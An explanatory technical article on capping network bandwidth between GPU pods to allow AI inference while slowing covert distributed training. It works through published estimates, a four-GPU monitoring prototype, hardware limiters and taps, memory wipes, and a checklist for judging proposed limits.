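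Writing answers is slower and needs only about 17 kilobytes per second. As a check, Scher and Thiergart calculated that text entered each pod at 45 kilobytes per second during Llama's training. Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

They then allowed for better training methods by assuming that pods could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress each one 100-fold. Together, these changes would cut training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second. The 10,000-fold figure is a rough guess, partly because the compression result they relied on came from fine-tuning. To make even this kind of training about 100 times slower, they set the limit at 125 kilobytes per second (1 Mbit/s) in each direction. They say a real limit would need much more input from AI developers.

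### How much saving the limit can withstand

The calculation amounts to a condition on the limit L:

I < L < G / (k × s)

where I is the traffic that inference needs, G the traffic of ordinary training, k the saving from low-communication methods and s the slowdown the regulator wants. With Scher and Thiergart's figures, L has to be between 85 and 131 kilobytes per second. Their limit of 125 fits, but there is little room on either side.

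The result depends heavily on k. The table assumes that pods can compute while they exchange data, so training slows down only when the exchange takes longer than the computation.

| Saving (k) | Traffic needed in each direction | Slowdown at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 GB/s | About 1 million times |
| 2,200 (data sent by each Covenant-72B site) | 60 MB/s | 480 times |
| 10,000 | 13.1 MB/s | 105 times |
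| 100,000 | 1.3 MB/s | 10 times |
| 1 million | 131 KB/s | About 5% |

A million-fold reduction in communication would therefore let training run under the limit at almost full speed, but this still looks distant. Training for Covenant-72B used about 73-fold compression compared with 16-bit numbers. With the same compression, pods would have to train for roughly 14,000 steps between exchanges, compared with 30 for Covenant-72B and 500 for the original DiLoCo. At 6.2 seconds per step, the pods would exchange updates about once a day, or fewer than 60 times in a 60-day run.

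The 100,000-fold row is more worrying because, at the same compression, it would require only about 1,400 steps between exchanges, less than three times DiLoCo's interval. Training would still be 10 times slower than normal, so a regulator would have to decide whether that is slow enough.

### Splitting one model across pods

A developer could also build a model too large for any single pod and pass activations from one pod to the next. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods of 128 H100s, each holding one stage of a very deep model. They make the model unusually narrow, with 5,000 activations per token, because this reduces the traffic. At two bytes per activation, the limit allows

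125,000 / (5,000 × 2) = 12.5 tokens per second

The Llama run processed 2.6 million tokens per second. Even if the developer compressed the activations 100-fold, the pipeline would handle only 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times fewer.

That comparison overstates the limit's effect, since the model in the example could be as much as 128 times the size of Llama. With no limit at all, the same chips would process only about 20,000 tokens per second with such a model, so the limit itself would slow them by a factor of about 1,600, or 16 with compression. The run would still be impractical, because even with compression it would process 1,250 tokens per second and take 25 years to get through one trillion tokens.

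### Loading the model

Loading Llama's weights at 1 Mbit/s would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a brief return to full speed every 48 hours or so. At 400 Gbit/s, loading takes about 16 seconds.

In those 16 seconds, the pod could also send out a complete, uncompressed update of 810 gigabytes. Averaged over 48 hours, that is 4.7 megabytes per second, or 37 times the limit. An unsupervised fast period could therefore help a hidden training run more than the slow link does the rest of the time.

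Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a better arrangement, in which the operator would first load the weights onto a server that the inspectors trust. The server would check that the model is approved and then pass it to the pod. They also point out that loading sends data in only one direction, whereas training needs both, so the connection could block outgoing traffic during the fast period.

Blocking outgoing traffic would not be enough without also checking the weights a pod loads. In 48 hours at 1 Mbit/s, a pod can send 21.6 gigabytes through the slow link, about twice the size of a Covenant-style update for a model like Llama. If it could also load any weights at full speed, it could receive the combined result of all participants' updates. Checking against a list of approved models would reject the partly trained version.

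### A prototype on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested bandwidth monitoring in July 2026 on two servers connected by 100 Gbit/s Ethernet, each with two A100s. A small program on each server read the network counters and sent the readings to a database, which raised an alert when traffic passed a threshold.

To represent forbidden training, they fine-tuned two fairly small models, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion. They spread the parameters over all four GPUs, so the servers had to exchange parameters and gradients constantly. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second.

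Text inference with Llama 2 70B produced an average of about 10 kilobytes of traffic per second. Image generation, at one picture every two seconds, peaked near 700 kilobytes per second. Short videos produced less traffic than images because the GPUs spent much longer computing each video.

The thresholds were 1 megabyte per second for sustained traffic and 2 gigabytes for the total in an hour. The first is eight times Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit per second. Training went far over both thresholds. Inference stayed under them except while the model was loading.

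Sarbakysh and Moskvin then repeated the Llama training with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The system still detected the run, because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

This version of DiLoCo was fairly easy to catch because it didn't compress its updates or spread them out over time. With Covenant-72B's compression, an update for an 8-billion-parameter model would be about 220 megabytes, and the servers could exchange nine an hour while staying within both thresholds. With the same compression, a single update for Llama 3.1 405B would be 11 gigabytes and use up five and a half hours of the allowance. A threshold that works for one size of model may therefore fail for another, and a test on four GPUs can't show which thresholds would work for thousands.

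Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe other weaknesses in the prototype. The program took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a short burst could avoid triggering the first threshold, though it would still count towards the hourly total. It covered the main Ethernet connection and PCIe but not the management network or any additional NICs. The most serious weakness was that the software ran on the operator's own servers, so the operator could easily make it report false numbers.

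The prototype only raised alerts. Slow sampling would matter less for a device that restricts traffic, because nothing above the limit would get through.

### Limiters and taps in hardware

According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering company Amodo built a hardware limiter in 2026. It uses programmable network processors called data processing units (DPUs) to restrict the traffic of each tray of chips in a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe the work as successful but give no measurements.

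Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026 built prototypes of network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable so that someone can check what it contains. For example, an inspector could record a sample of prompts and answers, run the prompts again on separate chips and see whether the answers match. This would give much stronger evidence of what a pod was doing than a count of bytes.

It also takes much more equipment. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of one step, computing a hash of every packet so that the operator can't change the record later. A server with 32 processor cores could keep up with a 400 Gbit/s link if the packets were not too small. A DPU reached only about 162 Gbit/s, because each packet had to pass through its memory twice. Amodo concludes that a server for every link probably wouldn't be acceptable in a system with more than 10,000 links, and that some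 plans will need specialised chips.

The target also changes as networks get faster. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes bandwidth as doubling roughly every two years, with the industry now moving from 800 Gbit/s to 1.6 Tbit/s. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists further open questions, such as whether an optical signal inside a cluster needs amplification after a tap splits it.

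A bandwidth cap would make a tap far cheaper. At 1 Mbit/s, a pod could send out at most 10.8 gigabytes a day, which fits on a memory stick. Even a 1 Gbit/s cap would leave each link 400 times slower than the one Amodo tested. An inspector could then record all the traffic and choose later which parts to examine.

### Inference traffic in 2026

Pods now need much more bandwidth for inference than Scher and Thiergart assumed. Their figures imply about 310 tokens per second for each GPU. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use 10,000 for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on newer hardware. At two bytes per token, a pod of 72 GPUs would need

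10,000 × 72 × 2 = 1.4 megabytes per second

This is more than 11 times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Ordinary training of the same model would need about 134 gigabytes per second in each direction, almost the same as for Llama. The ratio of training bandwidth to inference bandwidth has therefore shrunk from 1.5 million to about 93,000.

With these numbers, no bandwidth limit can both allow inference and slow low-communication training 100-fold. Inference needs at least 1.4 megabytes per second, but a 100-fold slowdown would require a limit of about 134 kilobytes per second. A limit just high enough for inference would slow that training only about 10-fold.

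Better text compression could reopen the gap. Scher and Thiergart think tokens could be compressed to less than one bit each, and at one bit the pod would need only 90 kilobytes per second. That seems optimistic for prompts that people write, and ordinary software makes the text larger by adding formatting and encryption.

Lucid Computing, which plans to build such a system, allows for this extra data in its design, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. The pod in this design is one Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs serving a model with 6 trillion parameters. Lucid had an AI model produce the estimates, and nobody has tested the design yet.

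| Kind of inference | Pod | Traffic | Multiple of 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text, Llama 3.1 405B (Scher and Thiergart) | 128 H100s | 85 KB/s | 0.7 |
| Text, DeepSeek-R1 (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 72 GPUs | 1.4 MB/s | 12 |
| Reading text, with formatting and encryption (Lucid Computing) | 72 GPUs | 5–6 MB/s | 40–48 |
| Reading mostly images (Lucid Computing) | 72 GPUs | 30–60 MB/s | 240–480 |

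Lucid's figures are probably about double what they should be. They are based on a rack speed of 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, but *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) gives that as the rack's speed for ordinary 4-bit operations, and 8-bit operations normally run at half that speed. Still, the prototype suggests a similar range for images. If two A100s produce up to 700 kilobytes per second, 128 of them would produce up to 45 megabytes per second.

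Video is harder to judge. Generating it takes so much computation that the traffic per chip is modest, as the prototype showed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test models that take video as input, which could receive a lot of data and do relatively little computation on it.

To leave room for all this, Lucid recommends a cap of 1 Gbit/s per pod, 1,000 times Scher and Thiergart's. It estimates that this would still make training a model with 60 trillion parameters at least 350 times less efficient. The model's training state would fill the fast memory of about 36 racks, so the racks would have to exchange activations constantly. Lucid also recommends sending every request to a randomly chosen pod, which would make it hard for one stage of the model to reach the next. If operators could choose which pods share a router, they could defeat the random routing, and training might be only about 25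 times less efficient.

Lucid's cap would do far less to stop someone from training a model that fits in a rack. A rack can train about 2.8 times as fast as Scher and Thiergart's pod, so a low-communication run of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 37 megabytes per second, well under the cap of 125. Even with the 2,200-fold saving shown for Covenant-72B, training would take only about a third longer. This assumes that a server outside the pods can combine the updates and compress the result. Random routing wouldn't help much either, because every pod needs the same update. Lucid leaves training inside one pod to later measures but claims that its cap would still prevent pods from sharing the work efficiently, which looks wrong for models of this size.

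### Serving a model across many chips

Scher and Thiergart's calculation also assumes that one pod can do all the work for a request. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that companies often spread a single copy of a model over dozens of GPUs in many servers. DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3 describes an even larger arrangement, in which at least 32 GPUs process the prompts and a separate group of at least 320 generates the answers.

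The two groups have to share the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. The cache is much larger than the text. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts it at 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 70 kilobytes for DeepSeek-V3. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, moving Llama's cache to another pod would take

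| Speed of the link | Time to move 52 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 4.8 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 7 minutes |
| 400 Gbit/s | 1 second |

Under any useful cap, the cache has to stay in the pod. The pod must therefore be large enough for both groups (352 GPUs in DeepSeek's arrangement), or the operator must give up some efficiency. If a conversation moves to another pod, that pod can receive the text and recompute the cache. Recomputing the cache for 100,000 tokens would occupy a whole pod of 128 H100s for about 2.5 seconds.

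The overhead is highest for AI agents, which may call a model hundreds of times in one task and add a little text each time. With Lucid's random routing, every call goes to a new pod and has to include the whole conversation. Lucid would also ban web searches and other tools from running inside the pod, so a program outside would run them and send each result back as a new request. Lucid expects this to require only modest changes to ordinary text services, but to be much more disruptive for researchers who experiment directly on the chips.

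Scher and Thiergart recommend setting different limits for incoming and outgoing traffic, which is one way to keep the cap tight. Most legitimate traffic goes into the pod, while training also has to send large updates out. Lucid estimates that a text-only rack sends out 1 to 2 megabytes per second. An outgoing cap of 2 megabytes per second would be over 60 times stricter than the one Lucid proposes, and the incoming cap could stay high enough for images.

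### Training inside one pod

A cap on traffic between pods has no effect on a training job that stays inside one pod. How much training an operator can do there depends on the number of chips and their speed. In the Llama run, 128 H100s performed about 5.1 × 10^16 useful operations per second. A 72-GPU Blackwell rack should reach about 1.4 × 10^17 if it uses 8-bit numbers and sustains 40% of its peak speed. The table also includes a pod of 1,024 H100s to show the effect of a much larger limit.

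| Training job | Operations | 128 H100s | One 72-GPU rack | 1,024 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 108 days | 39 days | 14 days |
| | 10^24 | 225 days | 80 days | 28 days |
| EU threshold for presuming systemic risk | 10^25 | 6.2 years | 2.2 years | 9 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 23 years | 8.4 years | 2.9 years |

Limiting pods to 128 H100s would therefore seriously hinder anyone trying to repeat the Llama run, but a single pod could still train a model like Covenant-72B in under four months. An operator with 100 pods could train 100 such models at once, for instance to compare different designs.

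More efficient models make the problem worse. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train. At the same efficiency, the 352 GPUs in its smallest serving arrangement would need

2,800,000 / 352 ≈ 8,000 hours

or about 11 months. A pod large enough to serve this model the way its developer does is also large enough to train it within a year.

A pod's limited memory offers some protection against its use for training large models. By Lucid's estimates, running a model takes about one byte of memory per parameter, while training takes 8 to 16. A rack with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory could run a model with several trillion parameters but train one with only about 0.8 to 1.7 trillion, unless it also used slower memory. Smaller pods would strengthen this protection but make inference less efficient. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning need far less computation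 than a full training run, so many of those jobs would fit in almost any pod that is useful for inference.

Regular memory wipes could interrupt long training jobs inside a pod. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the inspector gives the operator random numbers to write over everything in memory, then checks that nothing else remains. Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of a Blackwell rack this way takes about 43 minutes, excluding permanent storage such as disks. Wiping all the trays simultaneously once a day would take up 3% of the pod's time.

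A pod would then lose any progress it hadn't sent out through the capped link. At 1 Mbit/s, it could save 10.8 gigabytes a day, while the full training state of a model like Llama takes up about 6.5 terabytes. It could still save one compressed update, so the pod would also have to reload only approved weights after each wipe. Disks would have to stay outside the pod, because otherwise the operator could keep a copy on them.

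### A checklist for judging a proposed limit

1. What is the largest model that fits in one pod for training? The limit needs a separate calculation for models above and below that size.
2. Does the number apply to a chip or a pod, and to each direction or both together? Is it in bits or bytes? A mistake over the last point alone changes the limit eightfold.
3. Over what period does the limit apply? A cap of 1 Gbit/s averaged over a minute allows a burst of 7.5 gigabytes.
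4. What saving from low-communication training does the calculation assume, and what happens if the real saving is 10 times larger?
5. Has anyone measured inference on a full-size pod at its busiest, with long conversations, images and video?
6. Who checks the weights that enter during fast loading, and can anything leave at the same time?
7. How many operations could one pod complete in a year, and how many pods may each operator have?
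8. Does the limiter cover every path out of the pod? MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that taps must intercept all or nearly all communication to be effective. A limiter has the same problem with hidden radios and forgotten management cables.
9. Can the operator change the device that measures the traffic?
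10. When will someone revise the numbers? Faster chips call for smaller pods to hold back training, but they also serve more users and need a higher bandwidth limit to do it.
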